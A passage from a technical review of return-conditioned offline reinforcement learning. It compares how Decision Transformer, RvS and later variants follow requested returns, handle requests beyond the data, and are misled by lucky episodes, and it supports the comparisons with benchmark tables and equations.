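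| Training data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Robots: all episodes from an agent's training up to a mediocre level | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Robots: a mediocre policy and an expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Robots: one mediocre policy | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

An agent that earned exactly 50 every time, whatever the request, would have an average gap of 28.6. By that standard, Decision Transformer follows requests moderately well when the data come from an agent that was still improving, and so contain many levels of skill. Its gaps with such data were 7.2 on HalfCheetah and 8.1 on Walker, which fits what Chen and colleagues found with the same kind of data. When one mediocre policy produced all the data, Decision Transformer did no better on average than an agent that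 ignored the request. That comparison is a little harsh, since a single policy's returns tend to lie close together and rescaling turns a small miss into a large gap. But Decision Transformer also did badly with data from an improving agent on Ant, a four-legged robot, where its gap was 23.2 and it earned about the same return whatever the request. The part of the request not yet earned should reach zero as the episode ends. On Ant it fell in nearly a straight line and finished far below zero for all the requests, so the agent kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had earned what the user asked for.

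Yang and Zhang report that many models hardly respond to the request on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues saw an almost perfect match. The range of requests probably explains much of the disagreement. Yang and Zhang sweep the request up to the benchmark's maximum return, which may lie well above anything in the data, and report the root-mean-square gap between the requested and earned returns, which gives large misses extra weight. Suppose an agent matched every request up to 37, about the score Decision Transformer reaches on HalfCheetah with data from an improving agent, and earned 37 for every higher request. If the sweep runs evenly from 0 to 100, this agent's gap would be 29, while an agent that earned 37 whatever the request would have a gap of 32. Yang and Zhang measured 30.9 for Decision Transformer, so we can't tell from their figure whether it follows every request it could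 be expected to follow or ignores them all.

### Why a network can ignore the request

By the Bayes formula, a requested return affects the predicted action only if some recorded actions made that return more likely than others did. Suppose a single policy with one fixed action per state produced all the episodes, and their returns differ only because they started in different states. The state then predicts the action perfectly, so a network can reach zero error without using the return.

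When the data come from a mixture of policies, the return carries information, because a high return suggests that the better policy was acting. But the last few actions may already show which policy was acting, and then the return adds little to the prediction of the next action. The memory that raises Decision Transformer's scores may therefore make it rely less on the return.

For these reasons, even a perfectly trained network might not use the request. Real networks also fail to use it when it would help, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they simply joined the command to the state. They conclude that the training objective isn't enough and that the architecture has to make the action depend strongly on the command.

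Tanaka and colleagues looked for the cause inside Decision Transformer. The weights that a transformer gives to different positions, called attention scores, add up to one, so any weight on states and actions is unavailable to returns. In a model trained on Ant, they examined the scores at the position where the model predicts its next action. In the first layer, most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. They argue that most of the information about the request is lost at this point. Attention scores are only indirect evidence, since a token with a small weight can still have a large effect if the vector it contributes is large. Tanaka and colleagues also suggest that some models earned a constant return because they had overfitted to the most common returns in the data.

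### Giving the request a separate route

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy lets the command scale the features computed from the state. In the simpler of their two versions, with $o$ for the observation and $c$ for the command, the first layer computes

$$y = f(W_o\,o + b_o)\odot\sigma(W_c\,c + b_c)$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary activation function, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so each command turns some features of the observation up and others down. Their other version computes the layer's whole weight matrix from the command. Both made training more reliable, but neither forces the network to use the command, since it can learn scaling factors that barely change from one command to the next. The Lunar Lander agent that earned over 200 for most requests had an architecture of this kind.

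Return-Aligned Decision Transformer takes the returns out of the main sequence and brings them back by two routes. States and actions first exchange information among themselves. In a separate attention step, each state or action position then draws on the return tokens alone, so all of the weight goes to returns. The result $z$ is added to the position's own vector $x$ with a learned scale $\lambda$:

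$$x' = (1+\lambda)\odot z + x$$

The other route uses only the return-to-go of the same time step. A small network turns it into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust the position's features after the model has normalised them to a standard range:

$$x' = (1+\gamma)\odot\text{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta$$

On the robots, this design reduced the average gap by 44.6 per cent relative to Decision Transformer. It was more accurate on all twelve datasets, though on the HalfCheetah data from a single mediocre policy the gap only fell from 36.9 to 36.3. A better route for the request can't supply variation in behaviour that the data lack. On the games, Tanaka and colleagues report a reduction of 65.5 per cent, but most of that comes from Qbert, where Decision Transformer's gap was very large and varied widely between training runs. On the other three games, the gap fell by about half. Training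 took 28 per cent longer.

Tanaka and colleagues also removed parts of the design to find out which ones mattered. With Decision Transformer's gap set to 1, these were the gaps on the data from improving agents:

| Design | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Scale and shift only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Separate attention only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
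| Separate attention only, without the learned scale | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The last row is evidence against a simple version of the attention explanation, because that design puts all of the weight in the added attention step on return tokens, yet the gap hardly improves. Most of the gain on the robots comes from using the current return-to-go to scale the other features, which is close to what Srivastava and colleagues did in 2019. On the games, the separate attention step matters more than the scale and shift.

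Yang and Zhang's wider test was less favourable. Over nine locomotion datasets, they found a mean root-mean-square gap of 18.6 for Return-Aligned Decision Transformer and 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. On HalfCheetah with data from an improving agent, Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had a gap of 50.2, the largest of any method on that dataset. Tanaka and colleagues had measured an average gap of only 1.8 on the same kind of data. Without that dataset, the means are 14.4 and 20.2. An agent that always got its usual score would have a gap smaller than 50, so the most likely explanation is that the agent follows requests inside the recorded range and fails on requests above it.

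### Penalising actions in the wrong order

Yang and Zhang enforce their ordering constraint with an extra term in the training loss, which needs a value function $Q(s,a)$. At each training step, the program shifts all the return tokens in the window by the same random amount $\delta$ and has the model predict its actions again. If $\delta$ is positive, the new action $\hat a^{\delta}$ should have at least as high a value as the original action $\hat a$, and if $\delta$ is negative, at most as high a value. When the order is wrong, the loss increases by the size of the difference,

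$$\left|\,Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)\,\right|$$

and when the order is right, nothing is added. Using only the order limits the damage from errors in $Q$, which is often unreliable when learned from a fixed dataset. The usual loss for predicting the recorded actions keeps the policy close to the data.

The value function is trained alongside the policy. To estimate what follows an action, it uses the next action the policy would take if its request were raised by a fixed amount. Without that increase, the value function stays close to the average behaviour in the data. In a HalfCheetah test, removing the increase made the agent follow requests less accurately, mainly when the requests were low. Yang and Zhang suggest that there are many ways to earn a low return, with little difference in value between them, so the value function gives only weak guidance.

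Their model's root-mean-square gap averaged 9.0 over the nine datasets, less than half of Decision Transformer's. Its gap was 1.2 on HalfCheetah with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, while every other model they tested had a gap of at least 17 there. However, Return-Aligned Decision Transformer was more accurate on two of the three Hopper datasets.

Yang and Zhang also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data grows with the number of policies the network could represent, and the ordering rule excludes many of them. The argument assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it is only suggestive for these robots. The rule alone also doesn't explain the measured sensitivity to requests, because a policy that ignored its request would never put two actions in the wrong order and so would incur no penalty. The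 sensitivity must depend on how the penalty combines with the rest of the training.

Yang and Zhang also tested whether the request changed the robot's movement as well as its return. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Higher requests made the robot run faster, and lower ones made it move more cautiously. Yang and Zhang then tested the models trained on mediocre and expert data, without retraining, on running at a series of target speeds. They controlled the models only through the request, which they set for each speed by linear interpolation. Returns on this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Their model scored −142, Decision Transformer −765 and Return-Aligned Decision Transformer −755. A method trained on the speed task itself scored −39 with a short expert demonstration and −188 without one. This is good evidence that the request controls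 what the robot does, at least in a task where the return is so closely tied to speed.

The remedy gives up some of the simplicity of return conditioning, because it depends on a value function.

### Better scores are a separate matter

Two other variants of Decision Transformer, QT and QCS, also use a value function, but they train the network directly towards actions with high values. Decision ConvFormer, also in the table, replaces attention with convolution, which combines information from neighbouring time steps. Yang and Zhang's results show how well each method scores at a high request and how closely it follows requests across the sweep. All figures are averages over the nine locomotion datasets.

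| Method | Score at a high request | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Zhang's model | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |

QT and QCS score about 14 points more than Decision Transformer but follow requests much less closely. Yang and Zhang attribute this to both methods pushing the policy towards the most valuable action, whatever the user requests. A user who only wants the highest score would prefer them to Decision Transformer, but they would be a poor choice for producing video game opponents of different strengths.

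Calibration can also improve without any change in the best score. Yang and Zhang's model includes a small convolution layer that prepares the inputs to attention. Removing it raised the mean gap from 9.1 to 12.8 in a smaller set of runs, while the average score stayed at about 95.

This distinction matters for two designs from 2026, which feed the request into the network in a new way but report only scores. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* removes the returns from the transformer's input, leaving observations and actions. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the features from which the model predicts the action. This is almost the same operation as the scale and shift in Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, but applied once at the end. The average score on nine locomotion datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, with nearly half of the total gain coming from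 one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Hiding all but the latest return from an otherwise unchanged Decision Transformer gave only 75.3, so how the return enters the network matters more for the score than removing redundant returns. On 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle that involves a good deal of chance, all three versions did equally well.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* compares several ways of combining the return with the state outside the transformer's sequence. Joining the raw return to the state failed, much as it had for Srivastava and colleagues. Converting the return into a vector of 64 entries before joining it to the state gave an average score of 45.6 on six datasets of a simulated robot hand, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer. The best single design, which uses attention between returns and states, averaged 48.3, and choosing the best design separately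 for each dataset gave 53.1. The scale-and-shift method that worked well for locomotion failed on the hand tasks, according to the paper because rewards there jump suddenly and the model needs the sequence of past returns to detect important events. If so, the return tokens helped the model recognise its situation as well as specifying what the user wanted.

Both designs shorten the transformer's sequence by a third, which reduces the computation for attention to about four-ninths of what it was. It is unclear whether they also make an agent follow its requests more closely. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* tests each task with a single high requested return, for example 7,200 on Hopper, twice what Chen and colleagues used.

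### Requests for more or less than a given return

Users do not always want an exact return. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) added a third part to the command, a relation that specifies whether the agent should earn more than, exactly, or less than the given return. They made training examples by pairing recorded episodes at random. One episode's return becomes the number in the command, and the relation depends on whether the other episode earned more, the same or less. Since any episode can be paired with any other, the same data yield many more examples than they would with exact commands. In the ideal case, an agent told to earn more than 50 imitates only the episodes that earned more than 50, and the user can change this cutoff at run time.

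Ashley and colleagues first tested this on a bandit with six arms, where arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 2 a reward of 2, and so on. When asked for exactly 4, the trained agent mostly chose arm 4. It mostly chose arm 3 when asked for less than 4, and arm 6 when asked for more. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, requests for an exact return produced roughly that return, though slightly less at the high end. Requests for more than a given return produced returns only slightly above it, and requests for less produced returns far below it.

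All of these responses satisfy the command, but the bandit agent chose the highest return allowed and the CartPole agent stayed near the low end. Ashley and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples. The bandit agent kept only its last 100 episodes and was constantly asked for higher returns, so its stored episodes came to have high returns. The CartPole agent kept every episode, including poor ones from early in training. A user who asks for "more than 100" therefore sets a minimum, and how far the agent exceeds it depends on the mix of episodes it learned from.

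## Requests for more than the data contain

People usually train an offline agent because they want better behaviour than the data contain, so they request high returns. A high request can run into three problems. The return may be rare in the data. It may be absent from the data but achievable by combining the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another. Or it may be impossible to achieve with any sequence of actions.

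When the requested return is rare in the data, the Bayes formula still gives an ideal policy, but it is difficult to collect enough episodes to learn it. The formula is undefined if the return is absent from the data or impossible, and the agent's action then depends only on how the network generalises from the requests it received in training.

### When the useful returns are very rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment in which a useful request needs an enormous amount of data. In the starting state, action $a_1$ leads to a good state, where one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 per step. Action $a_2$ leads to a poorer state, where one of the two actions gives 0.5 per step. In both states, the other action ends all further reward. The behaviour policy chooses $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often, but it then takes the rewarded action only 10 per cent of the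 time in the good state and half the time in the poorer one. The best plan over an episode of $H$ steps is to take $a_1$ and then the rewarded action every time, for a return close to $H$.

To earn a return of $k$ by way of the good state, the behaviour policy has to take the paying action $k$ times in a row, which has a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. In the poorer state it needs $2k$ paying actions in a row, with a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. An agent conditioned on a return of $k$ therefore chooses between the two with odds of roughly

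$$a_1 : a_2 = 0.1^k : 0.25^k = 0.4^k : 1$$

Each extra unit of requested return multiplies by 0.4 the odds that the agent takes the better action. At a request of 5, the odds are about 1 to 100, so a user who keeps raising the request makes the agent increasingly likely to take the worse action.

This reverses only when the requested return exceeds $H/2$, which is more than the poorer state can yield. The behaviour policy earns any particular return of that size with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, so recording one takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion if each episode has 20 steps. A request for 0 also favours $a_1$, because most episodes that took $a_1$ earned nothing, but then the agent earns nothing too.

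Dynamic programming can determine from a single step that repeating the rewarded action in the good state yields a reward of 1 each time, and about one episode in twenty contains such a step. Return conditioning instead learns from the total rewards of whole episodes, which in these data almost never reflect what repeating the action would yield.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problem with neural networks in a navigation task. A point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre, and the data are 100 random walks of 400 steps that drift towards the top right. The researchers used the same walks in every version of the task and changed only the reward. In the hardest version, each step in the goal gives a reward of 1, but each step in a ring around it gives −1. The ring is larger than the goal, so even a walk that finds the goal usually ends with a negative total. Neither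 Decision Transformer nor RvS, the memoryless network of Emmons and colleagues, learned to achieve a positive return. Both also had trouble when the ring's penalty was removed. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, they did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method. The researchers tried at least six different requested returns for Decision Transformer, so a badly chosen request is unlikely to explain its failure.

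### Joining parts of different episodes

More data cannot help if the behaviour policy never produces the requested return from the current state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrate this with three states and two sets of two-step episodes. In one set, episodes start in $s_0$ and half of them move to $s_2$, where the next action is always bad and earns nothing. In the other, episodes start in $s_1$ and move to $s_2$, where the next action is good and earns 1. An agent that starts in $s_0$ should go to $s_2$ and take the good action.

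A value-based method finds this plan easily. The episodes from $s_1$ show that $s_2$ is worth 1, so the action that leads there from $s_0$ is also worth 1. But no episode that started in $s_0$ earned 1, so the agent's response to a request for 1 is undefined there, even with unlimited data. If the user requests 0 instead, the agent goes to $s_2$ half the time, still has a request of 0 when it arrives, and takes the bad action. Raising the request to 1 on arrival in $s_2$ gives a success rate of one half, and no other schedule of requests does better. Decision Transformer would fail even with that schedule, because its input still includes the start in $s_0$, and every recorded episode that went from $s_0$ to $s_2$ took the bad action.

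Yet Chen and colleagues found that 15.8 per cent of the paths in their shortest-path example joined pieces of different random walks. Two features of the example explain the difference. First, the model picks a new return at every node, instead of subtracting rewards from an initial request. It predicts how likely each return-to-go is and multiplies that probability by a preference for short paths,

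$$P(k \text{ steps remaining}) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k)\,(T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

where $T$ is 10, the length of the recorded walks. Relative to the model's own prediction, this favours a path of three steps over one of six by a factor of about 110. Chen and colleagues did not use this device in their other experiments.

Second, a random walker's next move doesn't depend on how it reached the current node, so any good ending from a node could have followed any walk to it. With enough random walks, the data would have included every path the model generated. The 1,000 recorded walks happened to miss some of them. The example is good evidence that the model can fill gaps in a limited sample, but not that it can combine policies that behave differently in the same state, which the three-state example requires.

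To test whether a network's generalisation could make up for this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a wall in the navigation task and built two datasets. In the easier one, some episodes move upwards from the starting area, and others begin at the left side and go to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods on this dataset, but Decision Transformer failed completely. It also conditions on earlier steps, and these matched the first kind of episode, which continues to the top of the plane. The harder dataset adds episodes that leave the starting area to the right, and there RvS failed too. In the easier case, when the request matched nothing in the data, RvS had apparently imitated the usual behaviour, which happened to lead to a place where the request made sense, rather than working out a route.

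On standard benchmarks, the same paper reports the largest advantage for value-based methods in AntMaze, the maze task for a four-legged robot. Yang and Zhang give success rates in per cent for several methods:

| Maze and dataset | RvS | Decision Transformer | IQL | Yang and Zhang's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.4 | 65.6 | 87.5 | 96.4 |
| Medium, "play" | 4.5 | 4.3 | 71.2 | 85.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70.0 | 76.2 |

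In the medium mazes, the return-conditioned agents almost never reach the goal, although the data contain enough information for the value-based agents to learn to reach it. These failures are not due to luck, because the mazes involve no chance once the episode has started.

However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that Decision Transformer did better than both value-based methods on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations were already good and the reward was dense, so the data covered high returns well, but they included too few states for reliable value estimates. With 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based methods' performance recovered.

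### What networks do beyond the recorded range

Chen and colleagues report that a user can prompt Decision Transformer on Seaquest with a higher return than any episode in the data earned, and they take this as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate. Their raw scores make this doubtful, because the same transformer trained without return tokens also scored above the maximum in the data. They describe the Seaquest request of 1,450 as about five times that maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. Decision Transformer scored 1,129 and the version without return tokens scored 969. On Qbert, the request of 2,500 implies a maximum near 500. Decision Transformer scored 2,216 and the version without return tokens scored 2,464.

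Most of the apparent gain over the data therefore occurs even when no return is requested. Plain imitation also appears to beat its best example by a factor of three to five, which is odd. The recorded maximum and the final score may be in different units, in which case neither game shows any extrapolation.

For the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues generally requested roughly expert-level returns. On HalfCheetah they requested half that, because the recorded returns were further below expert level and the lower request worked better. This was an early sign that requesting too high a return can hurt performance.

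Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem directly. On Walker, they varied the request for both RvS and Decision Transformer. With data from an improving agent, where most episodes have low returns, RvS followed the request up to about the highest recorded return and then got much worse. With the two better datasets it remained steady. Decision Transformer levelled off on all three. They then requested the expert return on nine locomotion datasets, without tuning the number for each. The last column shows RvS with two changes to its training:

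| Training data | Decision Transformer | RvS | RvS with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | 42.5 | 16.2 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, improving agent | 34.5 | −0.4 | 40.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy and expert | 87.2 | 83.4 | 91.1 |
| Walker, improving agent | 53.4 | 54.0 | 72.8 |
| Average of nine datasets | 66.7 | 64.6 | 76.5 |

On HalfCheetah with data from an improving agent, RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than random actions. Emmons and colleagues had avoided such failures by tuning the request for each task. But the drop in performance varies. On Hopper with the same kind of data, RvS scored 87.7 at the expert request, while Decision Transformer scored only 56.4.

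Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer stays steady because its attention can ignore a return token that makes no sense. To test this, they joined the return to the state at each time step, so that attention could not skip the return alone. The changed model followed the request more closely, but its performance fell quickly once the request left the recorded range. Decision Transformer's insensitivity to the request makes it hard to steer, but also seems to protect it from bad requests. This fits a result from Yang and Zhang, who tested Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, a model Tanaka and colleagues designed to use the request more. It had a very large gap on HalfCheetah when the sweep went far beyond the data.

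An excessive request also grows more extreme during an episode, so one that starts only moderately above the range in the data can end up far outside it. Suppose the user requests a return of 100 over 100 steps and the agent can earn only 0.5 per step. RvS receives the average reward still needed per step, which rises from 1 at the start to 1.5 after 50 steps and 5.5 after 90. Decision Transformer receives the total still needed, which is about 50 at the end of the episode, when the returns-to-go in the data are close to zero.

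### Making an excessive request harmless

One of Nguyen and colleagues' changes is a penalty for straying from good recorded behaviour when the request is very high. In training, the program takes episodes from the top 5 per cent by return and raises all their returns-to-go by a random amount $\varepsilon$, large enough that the initial value is at least the highest return in the dataset. The network still has to predict the recorded actions:

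$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(a_t - \pi(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon})\big)^2$$

Here $\omega_t^{\varepsilon}$ is the average reward per remaining step after the increase. The network learns to treat any request above the recorded range as a request for the best recorded behaviour. The method assumes only that this behaviour is a sensible response to an excessive request, and is not designed to achieve the requested return. Applying the penalty to all episodes instead of the top 5 per cent gave poor results on the Walker data from an improving agent, because the network learned to respond to high requests with bad behaviour as well.

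Their other change, reweighting, sorts the episodes into 20 groups by return and samples the high-return groups more often in training, without discarding the rest. On HalfCheetah data from one mediocre policy, the penalty alone raised the score from 16.2 to 40.7, whereas reweighting alone lowered it to 4.0. Reweighting trains the network more on high recorded returns, but still gives it no examples above the maximum. It was more useful in AntMaze, where the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and a user has no reason to request more than 1. It raised RvS's success rate there from 0 to 26 per cent in one medium maze and from 1 to 24 per cent in the other.

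A simpler remedy is to cap the request at the highest recorded return. The best request for RvS was this maximum on two of the three Walker datasets and 80 per cent of it on the third, so a cap comes close to the best request but does not remove the need for tuning. With both changes to its training, RvS matched or beat those best results when conditioned on the expert return.

Nguyen and colleagues object that a cap rules out extrapolation, and cite Qbert and Seaquest, where their method earned far more than the recorded maximum. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the Decision Transformer paper. With a request of five times the maximum, ordinary RvS scored −0.4 on Qbert and 0.2 on Seaquest, about the same as random play. With both changes it scored 19.1 and 1.4, while plain imitation without a request scored 17.3 and 2.1. The changes reduced the harm from the large request,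 but there is little sign that the request itself improved the scores.

### Checking actions against a value function

A penalty of this kind cannot help an agent find an action better than those in the data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with a single state and a reward of $1 - a^2$, where the action $a$ is a number. The best action is 0, but the data contain only actions with an absolute value above 0.5, so no recorded reward exceeds 0.75. Decision Transformer could not find the better actions, but a small network trained to predict the reward learned the shape of the curve well enough to point towards 0.

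Their method, Action Gradient, uses such a value network at run time. It starts from the action that the transformer proposes and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the estimated value:

$$a^{i+1} = a^i + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s, a^i)$$

It then takes the visited action with the highest estimate. On Walker, this raised Decision Transformer's score from 59.9 to 74.3 with data from an improving agent and from 67.6 to 76.9 with data from one mediocre policy. On HalfCheetah with data from one mediocre policy, it made no real difference. The method assumes that the value estimate stays accurate slightly outside the data, and larger steps made the results worse in most of the tests. The user also loses some control, because the method always chooses the highest-valued action, whatever the user requested.

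Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use a value function to keep the agent close to the request. Their system, Doctor, draws $N$ requests from a small interval around the user's request $g$ and has a transformer propose an action for each. A second output of the same transformer estimates the value of every proposal, and the agent takes the one whose estimate is closest to $g$:

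$$i^* = \arg\min_i \big|Q(h, a_i) - g\big|$$

where $h$ is the recent history. If $g$ is higher than all the estimates, the closest one is simply the highest, so Doctor turns an excessive request into a choice of the best proposal.

Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's true value differs from $g$ by at most $\rho + 2\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the distance from $g$ to the nearest true value among the proposals and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates. An action's true value is what the agent would earn if it took that action and then continued as well as the data allow. More proposals can reduce $\rho$ but not $\epsilon$. The bound covers one decision at a time, and errors can build up over an episode. When the request is far below the proposals' true values, the rule picks the lowest-valued proposal, and keeps doing so until the most the agent can still earn has fallen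 to what remains of the request.

To test requests beyond the data, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return episodes from one Hopper and one Walker dataset. Doctor's returns were closer to the requests than Decision Transformer's over a wide range, including near and above the remaining maximum. On three other datasets, each from one mediocre policy, removing the value check increased the average gap between requested and earned returns from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker. With only two proposals, Doctor behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned model, and it improved as the number rose to 300. The value function also appears to help join episodes. On three maze tasks that require this, Doctor averaged 93.0 and Decision Transformer averaged 26.0.

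Yang and Zhang's model, which penalises actions in the wrong order of value, should also choose the most valuable action when given a very high request. They prove this for the limit of an infinitely high request, assuming that the data cover every possible action. Recorded robot data do not meet that assumption, but the measured errors fit the prediction fairly well. On HalfCheetah with data from one mediocre policy, the model's best score was 65.3, well above the 43 that cloning earns. An agent that matched every request up to 65.3 and earned 65.3 for all higher ones would have a root-mean-square gap of 11.8 between request and score over an even sweep of requests from 0 to 100. Yang and Zhang measured 12.4. With data from an improving agent, the best score was 57.1, and the same calculation gives a gap of 16.2, compared with a measured 17.8. Most of the remaining error on these datasets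 may therefore come from requests for more than the agent can earn.

### When the system chooses the number

Another group of methods avoids excessive requests by having the system choose the return. Reinformer, as Lin and colleagues describe it, predicts a high but realistic return-to-go at each step and conditions on the prediction. It learns the prediction by expectile regression, a form of least squares that gives errors of one sign more weight. If $u$ is the recorded return minus the predicted one, the loss is

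$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)|\,u^2$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ the prediction is the average return, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the highest recorded return. If 90 per cent of episodes from a state earned 0 and 10 per cent earned 100, the prediction is 10 for $\tau = 0.5$, 50 for $\tau = 0.9$ and about 92 for $\tau = 0.99$. No episode earned 50, so a poorly chosen $\tau$ can itself produce a request that the data do not support.

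In the results Lin and colleagues collect, Reinformer averaged 78.8 on nine locomotion datasets and 63.4 on three mazes, compared with 73.8 and 28.5 for Decision Transformer. The large gain in the mazes makes sense because Reinformer predicts a new return at each state, so the agent can raise its request when it reaches a place from which another episode did well. Elastic Decision Transformer addresses the problem of memory by varying how much history the model receives. Lin and colleagues use a version in which the model keeps earlier steps only while the return predicted for them is higher than the current one. This lets the model stop behaving as though it were in a bad episode after a bad stretch.

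Neither device replaces dynamic programming. In the three-state example, the highest recorded return from $s_0$ is 0, so the system would request 0 there and reach $s_2$ only half the time. It would request 1 in $s_2$, but its request in $s_0$ does not favor the step to $s_2$. Some earlier variants that Yang and Zhang describe replace the recorded returns with estimates from a value function before training. The step from $s_0$ to $s_2$ would then be labeled 1, and the system would take it when 1 was requested. Predicting the highest recorded return also assumes that the agent can earn that return again, which may be false if the earlier episode was lucky.

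Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single model that plays many Atari games, chooses its target return much as in the shortest-path example. It predicts how likely each return is, shifts the probabilities towards high returns, and samples the target from the resulting distribution. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) adapt the choice of target return to each game, using only the offline data.

With all these methods, the user no longer specifies how much reward the agent should earn. The agent is in effect told to earn as much as the data support, so a user who wants a mediocre opponent in a video game cannot ask for one. The rule that selects the return still gives some control. If Chen and colleagues had weighted their shortest-path model towards long paths, the same trained network would have taken detours. But the developer normally sets this rule, through a choice like the value of $\tau$ or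 the exponent of 10, and that choice shifts the selected return higher or lower without setting a particular amount.

Yang and Zhang's model and Doctor both let the user choose the return to request, but raising the request beyond what the agent can earn has no effect. The errors of Yang and Zhang's model suggest that, on HalfCheetah, requests for 70 and 100 produce the same running speed. A user would discover the limit only by comparing the return the agent earned with the return requested.

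## How luck misleads return conditioning

An agent can fall short of a requested return even when that return is common in the data, because some episodes reached it by luck. The agent learns to copy the actions in those episodes, but may earn less when it repeats them without the same luck. The $\epsilon$ in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on how far an agent can fall short of its request reflects this problem, which remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly trained network.

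### A gamble that passes for a safe choice

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a single choice among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The second action is a gamble that gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The third is a different gamble, which also has a negative average reward and never gives exactly 1. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time.

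In 600 episodes, it takes each action 200 times. All 200 safe choices earn 1, and so do about 100 of the gambles at −2.5. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles with probability 100/300, or one third, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17$$

The agent loses money on average when the user requests a return of 1, even though it could earn 1 every time. No other request does better, because every other return in the data came from one of the two gambles.

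The size of the loss has no effect on the agent's choice. If the return from losing were −6,000 instead of −6, the same episodes would have earned 1, so the agent would gamble just as often and its average return would be about −1,000. The agent's choice does depend strongly on how often the behaviour policy gambled. If that policy had gambled nine times in ten, 45 gambles and 10 safe choices out of 100 episodes would have earned 1, so the agent would gamble 82 per cent of the time and average −1.86.

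Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this task. Its average return at the best request was −0.02 (standard deviation 0.24 across three training runs), which is consistent with the calculation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method, earned the full 1.0 from the same data.

### Why more data and larger models do not help

One third of the episodes that earned 1 began with the gamble. More data and a larger network can only bring the network's prediction closer to that share. The prediction is correct as the probability that a successful episode began with the gamble, but choosing an action well requires knowing what each action earns on average, including in the episodes that conditioning leaves out.

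Paster and colleagues tested whether more data helps on 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. In their version, the agent earns 1 for building a tile of value 128 and 0 otherwise, and the data are 5 million steps from a mixture of a random player and an expert. Decision Transformer did no better with all of the data than with 5 per cent of it. Better play was possible with the same data, since CQL won more often and ESPER, one of the repairs in the next section, won 81 per cent of its games. The table gives CQL's average return, and the average returns of Decision Transformer and a return-conditioned network without memory, each at its best request. The maximum return is 1 on every task.

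| Task | Decision Transformer | Network without memory | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

In Connect Four, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that one time in five it fails to play in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the training games come from a nearly perfect player, which can always force a win because it moves first. The other half come from a player that only drops pieces in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. That player's wins enter the data as examples of how to win, so an agent asked for a win sometimes plays as though the opponent were about to make a mistake.

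The Connect Four results are less consistent than the others. Paster and colleagues write that a return-conditioned agent cannot average more than 0.2 in this game. The network without memory roughly fits that limit, but their Decision Transformer exceeded it and beat CQL. An agent's design can therefore affect how much luck hurts it in a particular game. In the gambling task, where there is no history to use, both designs fail equally.

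### Selecting on a common effect

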